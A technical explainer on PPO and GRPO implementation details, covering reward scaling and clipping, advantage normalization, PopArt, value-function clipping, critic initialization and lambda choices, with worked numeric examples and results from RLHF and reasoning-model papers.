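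The program doesn't subtract the mean reward, since doing so could encourage Hopper to fall over early. Hopper earns +1 for each step it stays upright, but with the mean subtracted, an ordinary step would earn zero and a slow one would earn a negative reward. Dividing by a fixed positive number can't change which of two policies earns more reward. However, the divisor changes as the robot improves, so the same step forward can earn a different scaled reward later in training. At the very start, the divisor is estimated from only a few observations.

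The formula does not justify this particular divisor over others. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings of PPO without ratio clipping, the best configurations on Walker2d and Hopper used a setting labeled "rewards" rather than "returns." This presumably means dividing by the standard deviation of single rewards, which would leave the independent rewards in the example about seven times larger. The search also varied many other settings, but the result fits Hsu and colleagues' finding that a constant multiplier worked as well as the running statistic.

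### What reward clipping throws away

On MuJoCo tasks, the Baselines code clips rewards after scaling them, usually to between −10 and 10. If rewards are independent, as above, and average near zero, a reward would have to be about 71 standard deviations from the mean to reach this limit. Clipping therefore probably matters only early in training, while the estimate of the divisor is still poor, or on tasks with rare, enormous rewards. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, an ICLR Blog Track post that reconstructs the Baselines code line by line, found no clear evidence that clipping after scaling helps.

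Atari code replaces every reward with its sign, so any gain counts as +1 and any loss as −1. The practice comes from the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier Atari agent whose designers wanted a single learning rate to work on every game. The highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball, so unclipped rewards would produce prediction errors of very different sizes across games.

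Reward clipping prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points but counts as +1 after clipping, the same as a pellet. An agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores rather than how much. These goals nearly coincide in many Atari games, but where they differ, the agent can learn a different style of play. Van Hasselt and colleagues regarded clipping as a use of Atari-specific knowledge that wouldn't carry over to other problems.

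Reward scaling and sign clipping both keep the critic's targets to a manageable size, but only scaling preserves the ratio between two rewards received at about the same time.

### Why a constant factor cancels in the policy loss

Before each gradient step, PPO code normalizes the advantages in the minibatch:

$$\hat{A}'_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - m}{\sigma + 10^{-8}}$$

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in that minibatch. Baselines computes them afresh for every minibatch and not once for the whole batch, so the same action can have a slightly different normalized advantage on each pass. Advantages of 1, 2 and 3, for example, become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The first action was better than average for its state, but PPO now lowers its probability because the other actions in the minibatch did better still. In larger random minibatches this effect mostly averages out.

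Now multiply all rewards by a constant c, and suppose that the critic's predictions grow by the same factor. The critic's one-step error becomes

$$c\,r_t + \gamma c\,V(s_{t+1}) - c\,V(s_t) = c\,\delta_t$$

GAE is a weighted sum of these errors, so every advantage is also c times larger, and so are m and σ. Apart from the tiny constant in the denominator, the factor cancels:

$$\frac{c\hat{A}_t - c\,m}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{\hat{A}_t - m}{\sigma}$$

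PPO's clipped objective and its gradient are then exactly the same as before, and so is their balance with an entropy bonus.

Reward scale still affects how quickly the critic learns. A new critic predicts values near zero whatever the reward scale. At γ = 0.99, rewards that average 1 per step lead to returns near 100, and rewards that average 10 to returns near 1,000. Adam takes steps of about the same size whatever the scale of the gradient, so the critic needs longer to reach the larger targets. Until it does, the advantages contain a lot of noise that an accurate critic would remove.

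In Atari experiments with a single value output, *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam seemed to neutralize many of the differences in scale between games. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't adapt its step sizes, the agents performed close to random at every learning rate tested.

Reward scale also affects training through fixed thresholds. With global gradient clipping at 0.5, a policy gradient of length 0.3 and a critic gradient of length 0.4 have a combined length of 0.5, so neither is clipped. If larger rewards raise the critic's gradient to 4, the code multiplies both by about 0.125, and the policy's gradient falls to 0.037 even though the policy has not changed. Adam would undo a constant shrinkage, but the factor varies between minibatches. Value function clipping also becomes tighter relative to returns as they grow. If the policy and critic share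 weights, a larger critic loss pulls those weights further toward predicting values.

Reward scaling and advantage normalization therefore overlap in the policy loss, but only reward scaling helps the critic. This overlap explains the redundancy that Gronauer and colleagues found, but not the harm. One possible cause of the harm is that dividing by σ keeps policy updates at full size even when the advantages are little more than noise.

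### PopArt

The critic can also learn in normalized units while the rewards stay as they are. van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method of this kind called PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets." The network's last layer produces a normalized prediction n(s), and the actual value is

$$V(s) = \sigma\,n(s) + \mu$$

where μ and σ now track the mean and standard deviation of the critic's targets. Each new target Y updates them through moving averages with step size β:

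$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \nu - \mu^2$$

On its own, this has an awkward side effect: every change in μ or σ alters the predicted value of every state, including states about which the agent has learned nothing new. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights w and bias b at the same moment:

$$w_{new} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{new}}\,w, \qquad b_{new} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{new}}{\sigma_{new}}$$

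Suppose μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the network outputs 2 for some state, so the predicted value is 2. A run of larger targets then moves μ to 10 and σ to 4. Without the adjustment, the predicted value would become 4 × 2 + 10 = 18. The adjustment changes the normalized output to (2 − 10)/4 = −2, which keeps the predicted value at 4 × (−2) + 10 = 2.

Because the statistics change before the gradient step, a sudden huge reward cannot produce a huge error. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that a normalized target always lies within ±√((1−β)/β), which is about ±100 for β = 0.0001. They also showed that, under plain SGD, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the earlier layers, because those updates depend on the product of the error and the last layer's weights, which both grow in proportion to the targets.

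Using PopArt, van Hasselt and colleagues removed reward clipping from DQN-style agents without lowering their overall performance on Atari. These agents learn action values and have no separate policy network. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended the method to actor-critic agents, using running statistics of the returns to normalize both the critic's updates and the policy gradient. This normalization suits an agent that learns many games at once, because the games with the largest scores would otherwise dominate training.

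### PPO without reward clipping on Atari

In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), Sullivan, Huang and colleagues tested newer ways to make PPO robust to different reward scales. They took the techniques from DreamerV3, the algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and had done well on very different tasks with a single set of hyperparameters.

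Symlog compresses the critic's targets with the function

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

which barely changes small numbers but turns 1,600 into 7.4 and 89 million into 18.3. The critic learns the compressed value, and the code applies the inverse function to its output. Two-hot encoding replaces the critic's single output with 255 bins and spreads each target over the two nearest. A target of 2.3 between bins at 2 and 3 puts a weight of 0.7 on the lower bin and 0.3 on the upper.

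Percentile scaling divides the advantages by a moving average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, but only when that gap exceeds 1. This floor addresses a problem with dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when rewards are rare and so turns minor fluctuations into strong learning signals. Of the two remaining techniques, one pulls the critic toward a moving average of its own outputs, and the other mixes 1 percent random choice into the policy.

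Sullivan and colleagues added these techniques to an existing PPO implementation. They trained three seeds on each of 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and five seeds on each of 35 robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns always lie between 0 and 1,000. With reward clipping, PPO did about as well with all the techniques as without them. Removing clipping made PPO worse, and the techniques recovered most of that loss but still left it slightly below ordinary PPO with clipping. On the robot tasks, the modified PPO did worse than the original.

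Most of the gain came from symlog. Adding it alone greatly improved PPO on Atari without reward clipping, but slightly hurt it where rewards were already small or well scaled. Two-hot encoding hurt performance in nearly every experiment, perhaps partly because Sullivan and colleagues had to choose one range of bins for all games. Without symlog or clipping, this range ran from −15,000 to 15,000, so neighboring bins were about 118 points apart, more than the entire score range of a game like Surround.

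Percentile scaling worked best combined with the usual advantage normalization. The order of the two matters because if the percentile division comes first, the minibatch normalization cancels it, just as it cancels a constant reward scale.

Sign clipping held up surprisingly well, given that the study measured true game scores, which the clipped agents never saw. However, the study summarized results by the median across games, which barely reflects the few games where clipping changes the best way to play. The comparison may also make symlog seem more necessary for PPO than it is. The baseline kept value function clipping with a range of 0.1 and gradient clipping at 0.5, and both limits become far more restrictive when returns run into the thousands. Symlog shrinks the targets enough for these limits to be suitable again, so removing the limits might also have helped the baseline with unclipped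 rewards.

Adkins and colleagues included several of the same techniques in their grid search on simulated robots. Symlog on the critic's targets lowered PPO's tuned score there as well, and they suspected that rewards in their five tasks didn't vary enough in size for it to be useful. They also tested ordinary minibatch advantage normalization and two versions of percentile scaling. Only the minibatch kind raised the score more than it raised hyperparameter sensitivity. They criticized the earlier study by Sullivan and colleagues for not tuning its PPO variants. That is a little harsh, because Sullivan and colleagues had adjusted each technique by hand and run an automatic search over three settings with all the techniques on, and they kept the default settings because nothing improved on them.

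### One score at the end of an answer

The assumptions behind the running return don't hold in RLHF, because γ is usually 1 and the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. In a simplified example without KL penalties, answers are 100 tokens long and scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the program resets the running return R to zero after every answer. For each 100-token answer, it records 99 zeros and one score. These values have a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, and reward scaling divides by it, so every score is multiplied by 10. With 400-token answers, the scores would be multiplied by 20. Rewards would therefore get larger as the model learned to write longer answers, even though the reward model had not changed.

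The result also depends on the average score. If the scores average 5 instead of 0, with the same spread, the standard deviation of the records rises from 0.1 to about 0.51, and the multiplier drops from 10 to about 2. But a reward model's average score is arbitrary, because its training loss contains only the difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

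Without the reset, R at γ = 1 is the sum of every reward since training began. Its standard deviation therefore grows for as long as training continues, and the scaled rewards shrink toward zero. At γ = 0.99 this doesn't happen, because rewards from more than a few hundred steps earlier contribute almost nothing to R.

RLHF code therefore sets the scale in other ways, starting with the reward model. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After training the reward model, they computed its average score on the human-written reference summaries and shifted all scores to make this average 0. Ziegler and colleagues had also scaled the scores to a variance of 1.

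An arbitrary offset in the reward matters wherever the code contains an absolute number, even though the critic should learn to subtract the offset. Huang and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that lacked an end-of-text token, since the reward model had learned to score only complete summaries. This is a penalty when a typical reference summary scores 0, but with a reward model whose scores hovered around −5, it would reward the policy for never finishing. The offset does vary in practice. Across four seeds, the average validation score of the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models had a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with a spread of about 1.4 among the scores of a single model.

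Centering the scores leaves their spread unchanged, and the spread determines how strong the KL penalty is relative to the reward. If the scores double while the coefficient β stays the same, the penalty is half as strong relative to them.

### Reward whitening and shorter summaries

Ziegler and colleagues' code contains a function that whitens a batch of numbers, with an option to restore the original mean afterward. For rewards, the code uses that option. Huang and colleagues treat this step as optional in their reproduction, and apply it to the per-token rewards, which already include the KL penalties. With m and σ now standing for the mean and standard deviation of these rewards, the result is

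$$r' = \frac{r - m}{\sigma} + m = \frac{r}{\sigma} + m\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

Like the reward scaling used for robots, whitening with a restored mean divides the rewards without removing their mean, but afterwards it also adds a constant to every token's reward.

Huang and colleagues trained models with and without reward whitening, and used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 chose them over the human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so the lower preference rate seems to come from the change in length. GPT-3.5 generally chose longer summaries in this experiment, but Huang and colleagues could not tell whether it was biased toward length or whether longer summaries were better.

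They don't explain the shorter outputs, but the added constant may be the cause, because it can act as an unintended length penalty. For example, if summaries have 50 tokens and final scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, again without KL penalties, the reward per token has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. Whitening multiplies the final score by about 3.2 and adds 0.04 × (1 − 3.2), or roughly −0.09, to every token. Ten extra tokens then reduce the total reward by as much as a drop of 0.27 in the reward model's original score.

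The penalty becomes a bonus for length if the average reward is negative. Because the reference summaries score 0, a model that learns to beat them has a positive average unless the KL penalties outweigh the score. The constant has no effect on length if all answers have the same number of tokens, or if the code also adds it to the padding after the end of an answer. A simple test of this explanation would be to divide by σ without subtracting and restoring the mean, and see whether the summaries are still shorter.

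### Advantage whitening in RLHF

Huang and colleagues also whitened the advantages, this time with a mean of 0, as in robot code. The mean and standard deviation were better estimated than in PPO's robot experiments because each minibatch was larger. It was a full batch of 512 summaries of up to 53 tokens, so it could contain as many as 27,136 tokens, compared with 64 steps in the robot experiments.

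Constant factors cancel here too. Once the code whitens the advantages, the division by σ in reward whitening can affect the policy only through the critic and the fixed thresholds. The constant added to each token's reward does not cancel, because its total depends on how many tokens are still to come. Restoring the mean seems harmless, but when advantages are also whitened, it may be the part of reward whitening that changes behavior most.

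Little direct evidence shows how much advantage whitening helps language models. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note that whitening is described as important in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. Their own algorithm, which trains the policy through a prediction loss rather than a policy gradient, has no equivalent step. It reached about the same reward as TRL's PPO on summarization and dialogue, with settings that TRL's developers had chosen for PPO. This shows that RLHF can work without advantage whitening, but because the algorithm differs from PPO, it doesn't show whether PPO can work without it.

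### GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation

GRPO has no critic, so normalizing each score within its group of answers has to do all the work of turning scores into advantages. When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a fraction p of the group is correct, the advantages are

$$A_{correct} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{wrong} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The table compares them, for groups of eight, with the advantages that come from subtracting the mean alone.

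| Correct answers | With division: correct, wrong | Mean only: correct, wrong | Factor from the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 | 3.02 |
| 4 of 8 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | 2 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 | 3.02 |

Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, gives slightly smaller values. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing.

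*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) argues against GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. PPO code divides all the advantages in a minibatch by the same number, which preserves their proportions. GRPO uses a different divisor for each prompt, which gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. Liu and colleagues called this a difficulty bias and removed the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO. They also removed GRPO's division by answer length, which they considered a separate source of bias. Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's reasoning performance with fewer tokens, but because it combined both changes, this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

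For groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation has a moderate effect. It multiplies advantages by 3.02 for a prompt with one correct answer and by 2 for a prompt with four, a ratio of about 1.5. The absolute values of all eight advantages still sum to more for the prompt with four correct answers, at 8 compared with 5.3. Without the division, the sums are 4 and 1.75, so the division reduces the ratio between them from about 2.3 to 1.5. Larger groups allow more extreme cases. With one correct answer in 64, the multiplier is about 8, four times that of an evenly split group.

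Whether this counts as a bias depends on the goal. Let p stand for the model's true probability of solving a prompt, and consider a large group. Subtracting the mean alone gives, on average, the gradient of p. Dividing by the standard deviation changes this to

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

Davis and Recht pointed out this connection in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). GRPO with the division follows the valid gradient of an objective other than the average success rate. In this objective, raising the success rate from 1 to 2 percent counts for more than raising it from 50 to 51 percent. A developer who wants progress on hard problems might choose it deliberately.

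The argument is weaker for scores from a reward model. Suppose eight answers to a prompt all score between 2.00 and 2.02. The differences are probably noise, yet the division makes them as large as real differences in quality on another prompt. DreamerV3 prevents this with a floor on the divisor, but standard GRPO adds only a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

In experiments, the choice of normalization has mattered less than the theory might suggest. Mistral AI, in its 2025 report on the reasoning model Magistral, compared normalization within groups, normalization within minibatches and no normalization, and found no significant difference in performance. Khatri and colleagues made a similar comparison that year in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that their three options performed about equally well, and chose to divide by the standard deviation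 of the whole batch. *Tricks or Traps?* also recommends dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation, after subtracting the mean of each group. Subtracting the group mean keeps GRPO's comparison between answers to the same prompt, and using a single divisor, as in the original PPO code, avoids the reweighting that Liu and colleagues criticized.

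## Value function clipping and the design of the critic

Normalization gives PPO's advantages a suitable scale, but their accuracy depends on the critic. RLHF code inherited Baselines' clipped loss for training the critic, but control studies gave little reason to keep it. For language models that write long answers, the critic's initial weights and training targets mattered far more than clipping.

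### The clipped value loss

The PPO paper trains the critic on the squared difference between its prediction V and a target return. Baselines instead uses

$$L^V = \max\left[\left(V - V_{targ}\right)^2,\ \left(\mathrm{clip}(V,\ V_{old}-\epsilon,\ V_{old}+\epsilon) - V_{targ}\right)^2\right]$$

where the subscript "old" marks the critic's prediction for the same state before it began training on the current batch.

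Suppose the old prediction is 1.0, the threshold ε is 0.2 and the target is 2.0. After a few gradient steps, the prediction has risen to 1.6, with a squared error of (1.6 − 2.0)² = 0.16. The clipped prediction is 1.2, with a squared error of (1.2 − 2.0)² = 0.64. The loss is the larger of the two errors, 0.64. A small change in the prediction leaves the clipped value at 1.2, so the gradient is zero and training on this state no longer moves the prediction toward 2.0, even though it is still 0.4 too low.

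In other cases the gradient still flows. The old prediction is 1.0 in every row.

| New prediction | Target | Squared error | Squared error after clipping | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Raises the prediction |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.69 | 1.44 | Raises the prediction |
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | Lowers the prediction |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | None |

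When a prediction is outside the interval, its gradient is zero if the target is closer to the prediction than to the nearest edge of the interval. In the last row, the critic has overshot its target, and clipping blocks the correction.

Like ratio clipping, value clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch and doesn't strictly enforce its limit.

### A threshold in reward units

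Engstrom and colleagues point out that Baselines uses the same ε to clip probability ratios and value predictions. An ε of 0.2 always limits the change in a probability ratio to 20 percent, but it limits the change in a value prediction to 0.2 units of reward, which is a relatively tighter limit when rewards are larger.

On Hopper, unscaled rewards of about 1 per step give discounted returns near 100. If the critic's predictions moved by the clipping threshold of 0.2 per batch, they would need 500 batches to get from 0 to 100, but a run of a million steps has only 488 batches of 2,048. Real critics move faster because clipping doesn't strictly limit the change, but it still slows them. With reward scaling, returns have a standard deviation of about 1, so a threshold of 0.2 is much more reasonable.

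The large control studies found no reason to keep value clipping, and in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* it hurt performance at every threshold tested. Library developers kept it anyway, probably because they wanted to match the published Baselines scores and copied the whole recipe.

### Shared networks and Phasic Policy Gradient

Simulated robots mostly learned better with separate networks for the policy and critic. In video games, however, the agent has to extract useful features from images, and features that help predict the return can also help choose an action. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) found that sharing features was critical on the 16 Procgen games. But in a shared network, the policy and value objectives compete for the same weights, and the code practically has to train both for the same number of passes over the same data.

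Their algorithm, PPG, avoids this by alternating between two phases.

1. In the policy phase, PPO trains a policy network and a separate critic. The policy network has an extra output for predicting values, which the advantage calculation ignores.
2. After several batches, the auxiliary phase trains the extra output on the stored value targets, so that the policy network acquires features useful for predicting returns. The critic gets additional training on the same data.

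The policy network's loss in the auxiliary phase is

$$L^{joint} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\left(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t) - V_{targ}\right)^2\right] + \beta_{clone}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{old}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)\right]$$

The KL term keeps the action probabilities close to what they were before the phase began. Both networks use unclipped squared error for value predictions, although the PPO and PPG papers share two authors.

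PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. Because it trains the policy and critic separately, Cobbe and colleagues could test how many passes worked best for each. PPO did best with three passes per batch, but in PPG a single policy pass was almost always enough. More passes in the auxiliary phase kept improving results, up to about six. They concluded that PPO benefits from repeated passes mainly because they train its critic further. This may explain part of the benefit that Andrychowicz and colleagues saw from repeated passes on robots.

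PPG is weaker evidence that a more accurate critic improves the policy, because Cobbe and colleagues thought the shared features mattered more than the critic's extra training on these games. A single-network version that blocked the critic's gradient from the shared layers during the policy phase did almost as well as two networks, so the gain did not depend on having twice as many weights.

### How accurate the critics were

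In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how well PPO and TRPO critics predicted returns. A critic is usually trained to match its own old prediction plus the GAE advantage. On Walker2d, the critics matched these targets closely, even for states outside the training data. But their predictions were off from the true values by about 50 percent, so a low training loss doesn't show that a critic is accurate.

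The critic is meant to make the policy gradient less noisy, so Ilyas and colleagues also measured that noise directly. They estimated the gradient ten times for the same policy and checked how closely the directions agreed. They compared three baselines: the agent's own critic, a nearly exact value function fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy, and zero. Compared with the zero baseline, the nearly exact function made the estimates much more consistent. The agent's critic helped much less, and at the usual batch size of about 2,000 steps its benefit looked small. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with a critic.

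These results suggest that even a poor critic is worth having and that a better one could help a lot. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) searched randomly altered copies of the value network for one that fit better. They reported faster learning and higher returns on common control tasks.

### Value clipping in RLHF code

Huang and colleagues followed the setup of OpenAI's summarization work and clipped the value function with a threshold of 0.2. They made four gradient steps per batch, and clipping could affect only the last three. Their reward models' scores had standard deviations of roughly 1.4 to 1.9, so the threshold was 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations, which is stricter than a threshold of 0.2 in robot tasks with scaled rewards. Clipping may have slowed the critic early on, but the critic had plenty of time to catch up. The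 runs had about 1,950 batches, and a critic that moved by only 0.2 per batch could still move 10 points in the first 50.

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a ByteDance paper on training reasoning models faster, also includes the clipped value loss, which allows predictions to fall by 0.5 or rise by 0.6. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so sensible predictions lie between 0 and 1 and would rarely move that far in one batch. Clipping therefore probably has very little effect after the critic's first adjustments.

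These recipes show that value clipping carried over to RLHF, but not that it helps. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) turned off value clipping and ratio clipping together, so its experiment can't isolate the effect of value clipping. The algorithm published in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) trains the critic with a plain squared error. If the code matches the published algorithm, PPO can train well on long answers without value clipping.

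### Starting from the reward model

Huang and colleagues initialized the critic with the reward model's weights, as the earlier summarization work had done. A language-model critic has to process text, so random weights would be a poor starting point. The reward model seems a natural source because it also turns text into a number. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this initialization improved the first policy updates and reduced drift from the original model.

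The reward model is trained to score only the final token of a complete answer, so its outputs at earlier tokens need not be meaningful. Huang and colleagues found that these earlier outputs were almost always negative. In one summary, they started at −4.87 and reached 0.65 only at the end. A critic with the same weights would predict −4.87 at the start of that summary, so the final score would be about 5.5 points higher than predicted.

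This error did not prevent Huang and colleagues from training models to write summaries of up to 53 tokens, but it can ruin training on long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B on competition math, with a checker that gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model's answers soon became much shorter and less accurate. Length did not affect the checker's score, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were higher for earlier tokens. The critic's predictions rose over the course of an answer, as the reward model's outputs do, and GAE counted each rise as an improvement.

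A simplified example shows how such a critic can reward giving up. Suppose its predictions rise evenly from −5 to 0 over 1,000 tokens, gaining 0.005 per token and reaching −2.5 halfway. With λ = 0.95, GAE's weights add up to about 20, so a token that continues the reasoning at that point has an advantage of about 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. If the model instead stops there with a wrong answer, which earns a reward of −1, the final token's advantage is −1 − (−2.5) = 1.5. PPO would therefore reinforce stopping about 15 times as strongly as continuing.

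Yuan and colleagues prevented the collapse by training the critic before the policy. They froze the policy, had it generate answers, and trained the critic on the actual final scores. The critic's loss dropped quickly at first and then slowly. They interpreted the quick drop as the critic adjusting to the range of the scores, and the slower decline as it learning which tokens make success more likely. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100, and 25.1 percent with 150. They suspected overfitting at 150 steps, but on such a small test a five-point difference could also be noise.

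### Choosing lambda for long answers

Standard PPO uses the same λ for the policy's advantages and the critic's targets. With the usual value of 0.95, a final score enters the target for a token 1,000 places earlier with a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³. That token's target consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions, so the circularity is far worse than in Ilyas and colleagues' robot experiments.

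Yuan and colleagues used λ = 1 for the critic, so that it learned from the actual final score, and λ = 0.95 for the policy. Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), combines these separate λ values with critic pretraining. They argued that the critic's squared-error loss tolerates noisy targets better than a policy gradient tolerates noisy advantages. When they varied only the policy's λ, AIME accuracy was 34.3 percent at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1.

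In the ablation of the separate λ values, the version without them has exactly the same AIME scores as the version with λ = 1 for both networks, so the two are probably the same run. The ablation therefore shows that the policy benefits from a λ below 1, but it doesn't test λ = 0.95 for the critic.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, supply that missing evidence. They built on VC-PPO with several additions, and accuracy fell from 60 to 33 percent when they removed the separate λ values. They attribute the loss to a fading reward signal, which implies that the critic's λ was below 1 in this run. They also made the policy's λ depend on the answer's length l:

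$$\lambda_{policy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

The formula sets λ to 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so GAE's horizon, roughly 1/(1−λ), is always 5 percent of the answer's length. Removing the formula lowered accuracy from 60 to 45 percent.

Even with the formula, the final score has almost no direct influence on the first token's advantage, because its weight is about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, for any long answer. The early tokens still depend on the critic for their credit, which helps explain why accuracy was only 11 percent without critic pretraining. The evidence for the formula itself is mixed. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* reports 62 percent with a fixed λ of 0.95 and otherwise similar settings, although it also changes how the model generates its answers.

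Hu and colleagues' Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) keeps a critic but uses actual returns, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1 in GAE. Yue and colleagues report that it performed about as well as methods without a critic.

Yuan and colleagues wrote that using any value function in the policy gradient adds no further bias. That is true at λ = 1, but at lower values the critic's errors do cause bias. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, quantify the effect. In their bound on PPO's convergence, the term that carries critic errors into the policy is proportional, at γ = 1, to

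$$\left(1 - \lambda^{H-1}\right)^2$$

where H is the number of steps. It is 0 at λ = 1, but almost 1 for a long answer at λ = 0.95. The proof assumes, among other things, that the critic can represent the true values exactly, and Su and colleagues note that it does not cover neural-network PPO in general. The bound can't say which λ will work best, because noise matters as well as bias.

### Training without a critic

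GRPO and methods based on REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, avoid these problems by sampling several answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, for example, gives answer i in a group of G the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

where r is an answer's score. The average of the other answers estimates the value of the prompt without a second network. If the model solves a problem half the time, the average of 16 answers scored 0 or 1 has a standard error of 0.125. A critic has to predict the success rate more accurately than that to be a better baseline for the whole answer.

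Dropping the critic also saves memory, which Shen and colleagues emphasize as a benefit of GRPO. The saving is especially large when a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, as in Yuan and colleagues' runs. Training then needs no reward model or reference model, so the critic would be the only large network besides the policy.

GRPO's drawback is that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model reasons correctly for 4,000 tokens and then makes a sign error that ruins the answer, GRPO discourages the correct steps as much as the mistake. An accurate critic could assign them different advantages. Suppose the chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.1 at the wrong sign. The next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so that token's advantage is exactly 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. Yue and colleagues expect methods with a critic to have a higher performance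 ceiling, both for this reason and because a critic can apply what it learned from one answer to others.

A critic also makes it possible to learn from unfinished answers, whereas GRPO cannot compute an advantage until an answer has a score. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* generates answers of up to 24,000 tokens in pieces of up to 8,000 and updates the policy after each piece. It assumes that the value at the cutoff equals the critic's last prediction. The paper reports up to 2.5 times the training efficiency of comparable methods.

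### Critics against critic-free methods

The main 2025 results all came from training Qwen2.5-32B and measuring its accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over repeated answers. They include the result for DAPO, a critic-free method that Yu and colleagues published that year.

| Method | Critic | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, run by Yue and colleagues | Yes | 5 |
| GRPO, run by Yuan and colleagues | No | 38.9 |
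| GRPO, reported by DeepSeek | No | 47 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 48.8 |
| DAPO | No | 50 |
| VAPO | Yes | 60 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | Yes | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | Yes | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | Yes | 45 |
| Truncated PPO | Yes | 62 |

VC-PPO's lead over GRPO depends heavily on which GRPO run it is compared with. VC-PPO scored 9.9 points higher than the run by Yuan and colleagues, but only 1.8 points higher than DeepSeek's published score, which came from training data that DeepSeek has not released. On science questions and programming problems, VC-PPO scored about the same as Yuan and colleagues' GRPO run.

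VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is harder to dismiss, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61 percent. But only three of VAPO's seven changes to PPO concern the critic. Another trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO could also do. Without this change, VAPO scored 54 percent, which cuts its lead to four points. A controlled test would add the same imitation loss to DAPO, or replace VAPO's critic with a group average and leave everything else unchanged.

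In VAPO's ablations, removing any one of the three critic-related changes left it below DAPO, which has no critic, so a critic with the wrong initialization or λ was worse than none. A well-designed critic can at least match critic-free methods on long math problems. How much better it can be is uncertain, because VC-PPO, VAPO and Truncated PPO all come from ByteDance's Seed team, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, from a different group, only matched the critic-free methods.

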